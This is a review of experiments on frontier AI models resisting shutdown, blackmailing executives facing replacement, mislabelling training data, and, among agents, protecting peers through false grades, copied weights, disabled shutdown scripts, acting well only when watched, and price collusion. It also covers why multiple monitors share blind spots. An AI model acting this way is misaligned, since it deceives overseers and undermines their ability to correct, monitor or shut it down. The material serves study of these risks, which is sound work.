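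Schlatter and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything the user types. OpenAI trains its models to give these instructions more weight than the user's. The finding matters in practice because companies that build products on a model write the system prompt, and they would naturally put a rule about shutdown there. Some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly instructed not to.

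In February 2026, Palisade Research, the organisation behind the study, announced a demonstration on a physical robot. In simulated trials of the robot task, as in the earlier study, an explicit instruction to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it.

Thorstad argues that these results are weak evidence of whether an AI system would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. He notes that the maths problems could not harm anyone, that the study used only one task, and that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance. His last point is true only of the trials in which models were told to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, the three most capable models nearly always resisted.

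### What clearer instructions changed

A Google DeepMind team rebuilt the experiment to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted. The team's paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, gives the results of at least 1,000 trials of each version of the experiment. The team counted the model as complying only if its next action was to run the shutdown command.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
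|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the problems | 100% |
| Shutdown takes priority, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

The first figure, 7%, looks worse than it is because the team counted a model as non-compliant if it saved its results or tried to submit its answers early. Neither action necessarily prevents a shutdown, so the figure is not comparable with the rates that Schlatter and colleagues found.

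In the second version, whenever Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned a need to finish the main task or at least keep its progress. The team therefore rewrote the instructions to put shutdown first. They also told the model to keep running the command after the notice, because it had sometimes done nothing, thinking this was how to accept a shutdown. With the new wording, Gemini always complied, as did o3 and o4-mini in at least 500 trials each.

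BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week project, repeated the comparison on o4-mini using Palisade's code. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 trials when given a plain instruction to allow shutdown, but never when the wording was modelled on Google DeepMind's.

A model that never resists shutdown in 1,000 trials could still have a true resistance rate of up to about 0.3%, and one that never resists in 100 trials could have a rate of up to about 3%. If agents with a 0.3% rate received a million shutdown orders, they would resist about 3,000 of them. Google DeepMind accepts that resistance might reappear in a larger sample or a modified test.

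The team also tried Palisade's clearer prompts and found them less effective than its own, which helps explain why the two groups got different results. But it did not test Grok 4, the model slowest to respond to clearer wording, so its results do not explain that model's 72%.

Google DeepMind sees the behaviour as evidence of a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm. That risk could still be serious, because no developer can foresee every situation in which an agent's task will conflict with an order to stop, and small differences in wording had large effects in these experiments.

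### Three explanations

In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya list three possible explanations of the Palisade result: self-preservation, unclear instructions, and a learned tendency to complete tasks no matter what. Each predicts resistance in different circumstances.

| Explanation | When models should resist |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Even when the task is finished and the instructions are clear, and more often if the shutdown is permanent |
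| Unclear instructions | Only when the model can't tell whether the task or the shutdown comes first |
| A habit of finishing tasks | Only while a task is unfinished, but sometimes despite a clear instruction |

The habit could come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Training on many maths and programming problems rewards a model for right answers, which it sometimes reaches by getting around an obstacle, and probably rarely rewards it for stopping halfway.

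Self-preservation is the weakest explanation for the results of the maths test. A model that wanted to keep running would have as much reason to resist after submitting its answers as before, yet all three models in the Google DeepMind trials complied every time once they had submitted. Unclear instructions explain the behaviour of Gemini and o3 well, but they explain Grok 4's less well, because an order to accept shutdown even if it interferes with the task is hard to misread. A strong habit of finishing tasks fits Grok 4 better. The two causes could also work together, so that a stronger habit takes clearer instructions to overcome.

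Evidence is mixed on whether models resist shutdown more when it is permanent. In the 2025 runs, they resisted more often when the prompt included a warning that they would never run again. A programmer outside the project then rewrote the prompt as a scoring rule: the model earned points for finishing the task unless it received a shutdown notice, after which it earned points only for shutting down. Under that rule, the warning made little difference. A survival drive that a new prompt can override so easily can't be very strong, although the programmer had adjusted the wording by testing it on two of the models until it worked.

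Gerson and Aditya examined another case that looked like self-preservation. Each model took an arithmetic test after reading that, if it scored above 50%, its developer would not release it and would make it unlearn some of what it knew. DeepSeek R1 could score nearly 100%, but about 60% of the time it scored 50% or less. OpenAI's o3 did so about 32% of the time. The prompt said that the developer wanted to find out whether the model could be deployed, and R1's reasoning suggested that it misread this as a request for a low score. After Gerson and Aditya rewrote the materials, the rates fell to about 4% for R1 and 0% for o3.

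Their rewrites also indicated that the passage about consequences was not meant for the model, so part of the drop may come from the models following that hint. Both models still had the information they needed to protect themselves, but they hardly ever used it.

One reader of the Google DeepMind reanalysis disputed that "unclear instructions" is an alternative explanation to instrumental convergence. The reader argued that a model which resists shutdown in order to finish its task is reasoning exactly as the theory predicts. On this view, a clear instruction outweighs that reasoning without removing it, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful intermediate aim. A member of the team replied that the trials show this reasoning only for one task and one obstacle, and don't show that training has given models a general tendency to preserve themselves. The two agree on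 what the models did but disagree on whether the narrow reasoning will become general as models learn to plan further ahead, which a short maths test can't settle.

### Threats of replacement

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave each model a fictional company's emails, which showed that an executive planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The material also indicated that the company's decision-makers were unavailable and that writing to them would not change their minds. *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* reports how often models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown: 96% for Claude Opus 4, 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for GPT-4.1 and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

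These rates show that models from four developers would threaten a person in at least one situation of this kind. They don't measure how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, because the experimenters had closed off nearly every harmless way to avoid the shutdown. A model's behaviour in one test can also be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Claude Opus 4 never resisted shutdown in the 2025 maths runs, yet it had the highest blackmail rate of the four.

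The wording of the prompts may explain much of the blackmail too. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes Google DeepMind research, published in March 2026, which found that such results came largely from prompts that stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. Without that language, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing, and the researchers noted that business prompts hardly ever contain it. This supports the view that pressure to finish a task causes most of the resistance. Kahn also describes models that protected other AI systems from shutdown without such pressure, so it may not explain every kind of resistance.

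*Gram* (2026) presents a Google DeepMind system that places Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs with an incentive to sabotage something. The models misbehaved in 2% to 3% of the simulations, often from "overeagerness", which covers excessive pursuit of the goal and excessive role-playing. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes one scenario in which the model has to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommends replacing it. When an automated investigator removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights, the sabotage rate fell from 6.2% to 0.2%.

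Either self-preservation or role-playing would explain that drop. A computer that fights its own deletion is a familiar character in fiction, and the sentence about wiping weights may have prompted Gemini to play the part. Sabotage also became rarer when the investigator removed phrases that described the model as "a powerful agentic AI" in a "sandboxed environment". In reply to a reader, one of the researchers said that such sensitivity to trigger phrases is effectively a misalignment problem, because people will never avoid all of them.

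### Whether the model thinks the situation is real

A model that suspects a test may behave differently from one that believes people will really shut it down. In Google DeepMind's version of the maths test, Gemini considered in 33% of its non-compliant trials whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. The figure was 89% among the smaller number of trials in which it failed to comply despite being told in advance to allow shutdown. If Gemini thought it was solving a puzzle, it may have treated the shutdown as another obstacle.

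Suspecting a test can also make a model behave better. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, models protected themselves more often when they wrote that they believed the situation was real. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini usually acted more safely when it recognised a test, but sometimes misbehaved because it concluded that the test measured its skill at deception and that it ought to pass. We therefore can't correct for a model's suspicions by always adjusting the measured rate of resistance in the same direction.

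Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, dealt with this by making the test resemble ordinary work. They gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research software, and the tasks gave the models a chance to weaken a safeguard. For example, a model might review several changes, one of which upgraded the AI system that watches for scheming. A model that objected to being watched could find an excuse to undo the upgrade.

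The Gemini models did not scheme in this setting unless the prompt encouraged it. They sometimes schemed when the prompt gave them a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models, or urged them to think about their own situation. This setting tests whether a model opposes oversight in general better than the maths test does, because the model can finish its task without weakening any safeguard. However, a model waiting for a better opportunity would also pass, and the results cover only one developer's models.

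### Resistance to retraining

Bostrom's reasoning implies that an agent would resist retraining more than the shutdown of one running copy. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by asking models to label material for use in training.

Each model read a record in which a Claude model had refused, on ethical grounds, to do what its operator asked, and then had to label whether the Claude model in the record had followed its instructions. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the prompt said that developers would use records with that label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 74.4%. When the prompt said instead that developers would train against records labelled "compliant", the rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%, although the records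 and correct answers were the same.

A habit of finishing tasks can't explain the wrong labels, since the correct label would also have finished the task. Unclear instructions explain part of the behavior. Some models argued that refusing an unethical order complied with their developer's rules, and a stricter definition cut Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels to 6.7%. Under that definition, the model often declined to give either label, which is open disagreement rather than resistance. But when Lynch and colleagues kept the looser definition and added an official option to decline, Claude models still gave wrong labels up to 26.7% of the time.

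This comes closer than any of the shutdown tests to showing a model objecting to a form of human control. The objection is still limited, because the records concerned the surveillance of citizens and experiments meant to distress AI systems, and the models were protecting refusals to help with such things. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they would mislabel records to escape retraining in general. But an overseer who relies on a model's labels needs them to be accurate even when the model disapproves of how they will be used.

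In another of their simulations, an agent working on a fictional research project at an AI company had objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states, but the agent's managers had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. The other 11 models hid their interference in one of their 220 runs, though several often interfered openly. With only 20 runs, Gemini's true rate of hidden sabotage in this scenario could be from about a third to three quarters.

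Krakovna and colleagues had tested a preview version of the same Gemini model and found no unprompted scheming. Unlike their coding tasks, the simulation gave the model a history of objections and a recent defeat, which supplied much of the motive. The simulation may also have seemed artificial, since Gemini wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. Together, the results suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't try to weaken oversight during routine work, but may do so secretly when a situation gives it a cause to defend.

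### How much depends on training

Equally capable models differ in how much they resist, which suggests that resistance doesn't follow from intelligence and goals alone. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were both very likely to resist shutdown when the prompt didn't mention it. After a simple instruction was added, GPT-5 stopped resisting completely, but Grok 4 still resisted in most trials. In the labelling experiment, the error rates of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 ranged from 1.1% to 14.4%, far below those of the Claude models. Training is the most likely source of these differences, because each developer decides which behaviour to reward and which values to teach.

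These results don't support a ranking of developers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest of those error rates but was by far the worst on hidden sabotage. Lynch and colleagues chose records about subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, and they warn that other models might mislabel records just as often on subjects those models treat as important.

Changes within one developer's models are also evidence that training matters. Lynch and colleagues say Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests in later Claude models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test designed after the attack on Hugging Face. In the test, a model is given a difficult or impossible task, and OpenAI checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model that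 OpenAI released in September 2026, never did.

More capable models are therefore not necessarily more resistant, at least when a developer is working to prevent a failure it has already seen. It is harder to know whether the improvement extends to unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

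Records of real use avoid some of the problems of staged tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, during internal work, the model occasionally got round safety checks or broken permission controls. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no independent goal. A habit of finishing tasks would produce this behaviour. Cases where a model knows in advance about a real shutdown are rarer, but IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) reports that one OpenAI model considered arranging its own restart, then dropped the idea and alerted a researcher.

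Finding out why a model resists may become harder as models gain more control over their written reasoning. The Google DeepMind team traced Gemini's behaviour to its unfinished task partly by reading that reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control than its predecessor over what its reasoning reveals, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 one of the most capable models it has tested at controlling its written reasoning. With models like these, experimenters will have to rely more on changing one part of a situation at a time and watching what the model does.

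## Experiments in which AI agents deal with other AI agents

If people use one AI system to monitor another, the monitor has to report honestly even when its report will get the other system shut down. In spring 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz published *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a test of whether language models do this. They use "peer-preservation" to mean a model acting to protect another model.

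### Protecting another AI from shutdown

The researchers invented an AI company called OpenBrain and gave each model a routine job there. As Kahn (2026), in *研究发现:人工智能模型会暗中密谋,保护同伴不被关闭*, explains, the model either graded another AI agent's work or managed the server that held the agent's weights. If it did the job honestly, the other agent would be lost. Nothing in the instructions asked the model to protect that agent. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication by another team, describes six jobs:

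| Job | What honest work leads to | How a model could protect the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Grade a year of financial results | Steady losses earn a C, which triggers shutdown | Give a higher grade |
| Score 20 of the agent's answers | The score falls below the pass mark | Report a false pass |
| Do the same scoring with access to the shutdown settings | The score falls below the pass mark | Turn off the shutdown |
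| Do the same scoring, sometimes unmonitored, and shut down an agent that fails | The model must shut the agent down | Obey only when watched |
| Move recent files off a server that is closing | The agent's weights are too old to qualify | Move them anyway |
| Delete files to free space on a server that is closing | The weights disappear with the server | Copy them to another server |

Each model also learned how well it had worked with the other agent, summed up in a trust score out of 10: 9.5 for a cooperative partner, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. For false grades, the researchers subtracted a baseline rate so that ordinary marking errors would not count as protection.

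The first release covered seven models, and the final paper added Claude Opus 4.5. All eight models, from six developers, showed peer-preservation. They protected even agents they recognised as uncooperative, but they protected cooperative ones more, at a rate that peaked at 99%. Models also protected themselves more when another agent was present.

Kahn describes models that appeared to grade accurately when observed, but altered the scores or secretly saved the other model's weights when they believed they were unobserved. The two Claude models sometimes refused the job openly because they considered the shutdown unethical. Open refusal is disagreement rather than resistance, and it does less damage because the operator knows to find another reviewer.

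The replication repeated the tests that had given clear results on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, job and relationship. Protection again increased with trust in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they ran Gemini 3 Flash again with the same setup, possibly because Google had altered the model between runs. We can therefore be fairly confident that the behaviour exists, but not that a particular rate still holds.

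Training may change the form of the behaviour without making it rarer. The replication followed one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training after it had learned to use tools. The rates for the four kinds of misconduct added up to 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 points at the three stages. Over the same period, the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, while the rate of obeying only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who measured only the copying would have wrongly concluded that misconduct had fallen sharply. Larger models may not follow the same pattern.

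### Would a different developer's model be a stricter watcher?

The effect of diversity depends partly on whether a model protects other developers' systems as readily as copies of itself. The rates from the Berkeley experiment don't show this, because its three relationships differed in how cooperative the other agent had been, not in who had built it.

The closest test is the replication's comparison between AI agents and people, which kept the history of the relationship the same but replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the rate of protection did not differ significantly between the two, so the models did not show a special loyalty to AI. A model that treats a person and an AI agent alike probably also treats agents from different companies much the same, in which case using a reviewer from another developer would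 not remove the bias.

*SurvAIval* (2026), a set of tests of self-preservation, includes one in which an agent labelled transcripts that would be used to train a lie detector for AI. The agent mislabelled 21% of deceptive transcripts when the detector would monitor the agent itself, but 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. If a model regards a copy as itself, copies might cover for one another about three times as often as independently built systems would. If it regards a copy as another colleague, using different systems would do little to reduce such covering up. The experiment does not show how models regard their copies.

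*SurvAIval* also suggests that "loyalty" may be the wrong word for some of this behaviour, because agents can resist out of concern for the people who depend on a system. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of trials, but in 54% when the memory also contained a free clinic's only copy of its notes. In a different scenario, agents resisted a cost cut more often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%) than when it would remove the agent (51%).

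### What the critics dispute

The Berkeley researchers give two explanations in *I'm sorry Hal, I can't say that* (2026), without claiming that models feel friendship. Models may have absorbed human habits of loyalty from their training text, or their safety training may have taught them to avoid harm so broadly that deleting a working AI counts as harm. The second explanation would also explain why models protected human employees.

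Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports several objections to the study. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai finds the result unsurprising, since people tend to be protective and models learn from people. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thinks the study makes AI sound too human, and that models are "just doing weird things". Others suspect that the models recognised a simulation and behaved accordingly. Yujin Potter, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the name describes an outcome, not "an intrinsic motive".

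Potter's reply addresses the complaint about human language but not the one about simulation. Experiments on single models have shown that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can shift results in either direction. Confusion about the instructions is a less likely explanation, at least for Kimi K2.5. When that model broke the rules in the replication, its written reasoning contained both an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a justification 99% of the time. By the definition used here, that makes it a hostile system in those runs, even if its reasons were kind.

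Operators can respond to this result without knowing the reviewer's motive. In these experiments, the reviewer knew its history with the other agent and that a low score meant shutdown. An operator could withhold both facts, which fits Drexler's view that systems collude less when they know little about their situation. Withholding them would be harder in a company where agents share files and work together for months.

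### The Stuttgart and Oxford study

A second team, from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, told agents to supervise another system and switch it off if necessary. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026) reports that the agents tried to prevent the other system's shutdown in 38.3% of cases. They changed shutdown scripts or deleted important files, and some discussed how to avoid setting off a warning. One said a shutdown would be comparable to murder if it destroyed the other system's memory or identity. The researchers think the agents were reproducing arguments and behaviour from their training data.

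Press accounts disagree about what the percentage measures. *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026), a Stuttgarter Zeitung interview with the researcher Thilo Hagendorff, describes it as the share of agents that sabotage their shutdown. *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre Abschaltung* (2026), in the partisan German magazine Zuerst!, describes it as the share of test runs. The two shares can differ widely if several agents take part in a run. If 38.3% of three-agent runs included sabotage, and the agents acted independently, each agent would have sabotaged the shutdown in about 15% of runs.

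Sabotage was more common when more agents took part. This could be because a larger group is more likely to include at least one saboteur, or because the agents encouraged each other. Zuerst! reports that some agents cooperated to save a partner, but the higher rate alone doesn't show that cooperation caused it.

The same magazine reports that the agents had no task that the shutdown would have interrupted. If so, the study complements the single-model tests, where much of the resistance came from unfinished work. The magazine also reports that an explicit ban reduced sabotage but did not eliminate it, and that sabotage was less common when the shutdown was presented as routine and more common when it was more final. The 38.3% figure therefore depends on the mix of situations tested, and an operator whose agents are routinely stopped and restarted should probably expect less sabotage.

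### Acting alike by default and on purpose

Agents that want to cooperate against their supervisors need to settle on the same plan. Restricting communication, which Drexler hopes will prevent this, will not be enough if the agents can guess what the others will do. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models make such guesses. It distinguishes "primary" monoculture, in which models act alike with no incentive to do so, from "strategic" monoculture, in which models adjust how similarly they act in response to incentives.

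In one experiment, 16 models and 301 people answered twelve open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. In one version, any valid answer would do. In another, the respondent earned a reward only by giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and in a third, only by giving a different one. The partners could not communicate. Each model answered every question 50 times in each version.

The measure is the agreement rate, the chance that two independent answers match. If a model answers "blue" 80% of the time and "green" 20%, two copies of it agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. If a different model answers "blue" or "red" half the time each, the two models agree only when both answer "blue", which happens 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the time.

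| Who is paired | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The first column shows the primary monoculture. When there was nothing to gain from agreeing, even different models agreed more than twice as often as people did. The change from that column to the others shows the strategic part. For example, when models could name any number, a reward for matching raised the share of "1" answers from 5.8% to 78.8%, because each model could expect the others to choose "1" too.

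When Ballestero and colleagues told the models to think thoroughly both with and without a reward, the reward raised agreement by roughly 26 points, both between copies and between different models. People gained 17 points. The models' gains were smaller, 14 points for copies and 16 for different models, when only the version with a reward included that instruction. Adding it to the version without a reward lowered agreement there to 45% for copies and 26% for different models. Most of the models' written reasoning also discussed how to anticipate the partner's choice.

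This result is mixed for people who want to prevent collusion by using varied systems. Different models matched less often than copies did, but still more often than people, and they did so without communicating. Hiding the partner's identity may not help much either, since telling models that they were facing an identical copy increased matching by only 1.7 points. Naming the same colour is far easier than planning a secret plot, where a wrong guess could expose the plotters. The experiment also tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

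Rewarding agents for giving different answers is closer to what people want from several watchers. If two reviewers separately choose which part of a large program to inspect, the program is safer when they choose different parts. Even with this reward, copies of the same model gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 8% for different models.

A change of procedure also removed much of the agreement. The researchers had 14 of the models list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random. Agreement between copies fell to 12%, from 26% when the same models had only the reward to guide them, and agreement between different models fell from 8% to 3%. An operator could therefore get part of the benefit of variety by randomly assigning copies to look in different places, but this would not help if every copy had been trained to overlook the same flaw.

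### Copies that collude and copies that fight

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports how groups of Claude agents behaved in extended interactions, including a market. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, with the same wholesale price of 10, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they could message each other privately, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One remarked that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct communication channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

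In theory, having more sellers should make collusion harder. Suppose every seller charges 16, making a profit of 6 on each sale, and they share the customers equally. With three sellers, each earns an average of 2 per customer. A seller that slightly undercuts the others earns almost 6 per customer for one round, then nothing if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost. Keeping to the agreement pays only if a seller values each round at least two-thirds as much as the one before. With eight sellers, the threshold rises to seven-eighths. The agents were willing to collude even though they were supposed to compete, so the temptation to undercut was not enough to prevent collusion.

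In another game, the agents' similarity made cooperation harder to sustain. They repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or betray one another, and could talk between rounds. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward. The similarity that helps copies start cooperating can therefore also keep them from continuing. Yudkowsky expects AI systems to reach the arrangement that suits them all best, but these models did not.

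Copies of the same model also fought when people gave them incompatible jobs. Anthropic put three agents running the same model to work on one piece of software and told each to translate it into a different programming language. None knew at the start that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other. They stopped each other's programs, locked each other out of accounts and disguised harmful code as another agent's work.

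The outcome depended heavily on the model. Across 120 runs each, Claude Mythos 5 agents reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. In many of the runs that reached a truce, agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. Even the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace, and a more capable model can lock rivals out faster.

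This experiment supports one part of Drexler's case. Agents with identical training still opposed each other once their tasks conflicted, so people may be able to create rivalry between copies by giving them opposed roles. The experiment also shows that rivalry can do harm, because the agents damaged the system that all three were supposed to be improving. Agents running on the more recent models made peace quickly, which is welcome when the dispute is a misunderstanding but less so when people are relying on the rivalry as a safeguard.

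Anthropic also tested whether copies of a model would accept important information that only one of them had. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had information that the others lacked, and together they had enough to choose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts was nearly always right. A group of AI monitors could fail in the same way if one noticed something suspicious and the others talked it out of raising the alarm.

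The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* draws a similar conclusion from real events, including the attack on Hugging Face: agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group, and misalignment that arises during a task may affect many instances at once.

### Mixed groups

Some failures differ by developer. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) tested what a manager AI does when a subordinate AI refuses a task. Anthropic's models neither threatened the subordinate nor pretended that the work was done. All the other developers' models made threats, and Grok and Gemini also falsely reported that the task was complete. A second manager from a different developer could have exposed the false reports. Using models from different developers offers less protection against peer-preservation, which appeared in models from all six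 developers tested.

Agents can also behave differently in a mixed population. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model for all their agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed the models. All five had the same roles, rules and starting conditions. The agents had to maintain their resources and could make laws by voting on proposals, which needed 70% to pass.

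*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that all ten agents in the Grok town died within four days. All ten in the GPT-5-mini town also died, but with little violence. All ten Gemini agents survived, though there was conflict and property destruction towards the end. Three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived. At least one town achieved stable government by discussion, and by elimination it was probably the Claude town.

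On these figures, the mixed town did better than the worst single-model towns and worse than the best, as we would expect if variety mainly prevented extremes. But there was only one town of each kind. Anthropic's software conflict ended differently from run to run even with the same model, so all or none of the agents in a second mixed town might have survived. Deaths are also a poor measure of hostility in these towns, since agents could die without being attacked.

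Akkil and colleagues put more weight on the finding that agents using the same model behaved differently in the mixed town than they did when every agent used that model. If this holds up, a developer can't establish how safe a model will be in a varied population by testing it only with copies of itself. Its behaviour would depend partly on systems that other companies built and can change without notice.

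The towns were not a fair test of whether AI systems would police one another. Agents could file a report at a police station, but *Guardrails Between Agents* points out that reports had no effect and no crime was ever punished. Reporting a violent neighbour therefore took up an agent's time without stopping the neighbour.

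## Measurements of how alike today's AI systems are

A company that uses another developer's model to check its own agents relies on the two models making different mistakes, because extra monitors add little if their errors are strongly correlated. Researchers have measured these correlations for many models, but mostly on test questions and hardly at all on hostile behaviour.

### Shared origins

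Models from different developers have a lot in common because the developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods to turn the resulting model into an assistant. Some also train on text generated by other models. Many products don't have their own base model. The Tülu 3 models, for example, are versions of Llama 3.1 with different later training.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) investigated which stage of training makes a model's answers alike. They took a version of Llama 3.1 that had not yet learned to follow instructions and taught it to do so with about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When they then asked for metaphors about time, the model did not use the sandwich comparison, and 48% of its answers compared time to a river. It learned the sandwich comparison only when they repeated that example five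 to seven times, but a single example was enough to reinforce a comparison it already tended to make.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that a model gets such preferences from its original training text, and that later training reveals and strengthens them. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) notes that most earlier researchers blamed the later training. Both could be right, since strengthening a preference also makes answers more alike. But if the preferences come from the original text, a developer can't make its model very different just by writing its own examples. The evidence for that is weak, because it comes from one small model's metaphors. *Narrowing the Horizon* also reports that models lose more variety when they train on other models' output, and that people who use them start to write more alike, which could further reduce the variety of future training text.

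The problem is worse inside a single company, which may build all its agents on one model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for agents built on similar models all failing on the same input. Operators may not notice such a failure, according to Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026), because five reviewers that share a blind spot will all approve the work, which looks just like a successful check. The report recommends treating unanimous agreement about an unfamiliar case as a possible warning, and adding human review or fixed rules where possible.

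### Counting shared mistakes

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity because accurate models often agree simply by both being right. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. Two models that are each right half the time, and whose errors are also unrelated, will match on only 50%.

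A measure called error consistency corrects for this. It takes the agreement above the chance level and divides it by the most that was possible:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two 90% models matched on 91% of questions, their score would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The 50% models would need to match on 75% to get the same score. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for how confident each model was. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

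Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. An operator who has one model mark another's work may therefore still get biased scores.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. On 14,042 four-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

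Having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points on the first set. Accuracy had a much larger effect, with agreement rising by about 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the second set the two effects were closer, at about 7 and 5 points. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the models were related. A buyer therefore can't tell from the companies' names whether two models are independent.

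Some of these shared mistakes may come from errors in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and found some where nearly all the models agreed because the question was flawed. Such questions make up a larger share of a better model's apparent errors. If 2% of a test's official answers are wrong, they account for 4% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 50%, but 20% of those of a model that scores 90%. Flawed questions could therefore explain part of the trend towards more similar mistakes.

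Models can also fail together just because some questions are hard. Suppose two models each get 10% of easy questions wrong and 50% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of each. Even if their errors are otherwise unrelated, both will be wrong on 13% of the questions, more than the 9% expected from their overall error rate of 30%. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the data from both sets of questions and allowed for difficulty. Most of the correlations shrank, and some became slightly negative.

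A low correlation doesn't prove that the models are independent. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation almost disappeared, although those models probably share much of their design. If every model in a sample has the same weakness, the questions that expose it just look hard. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies.

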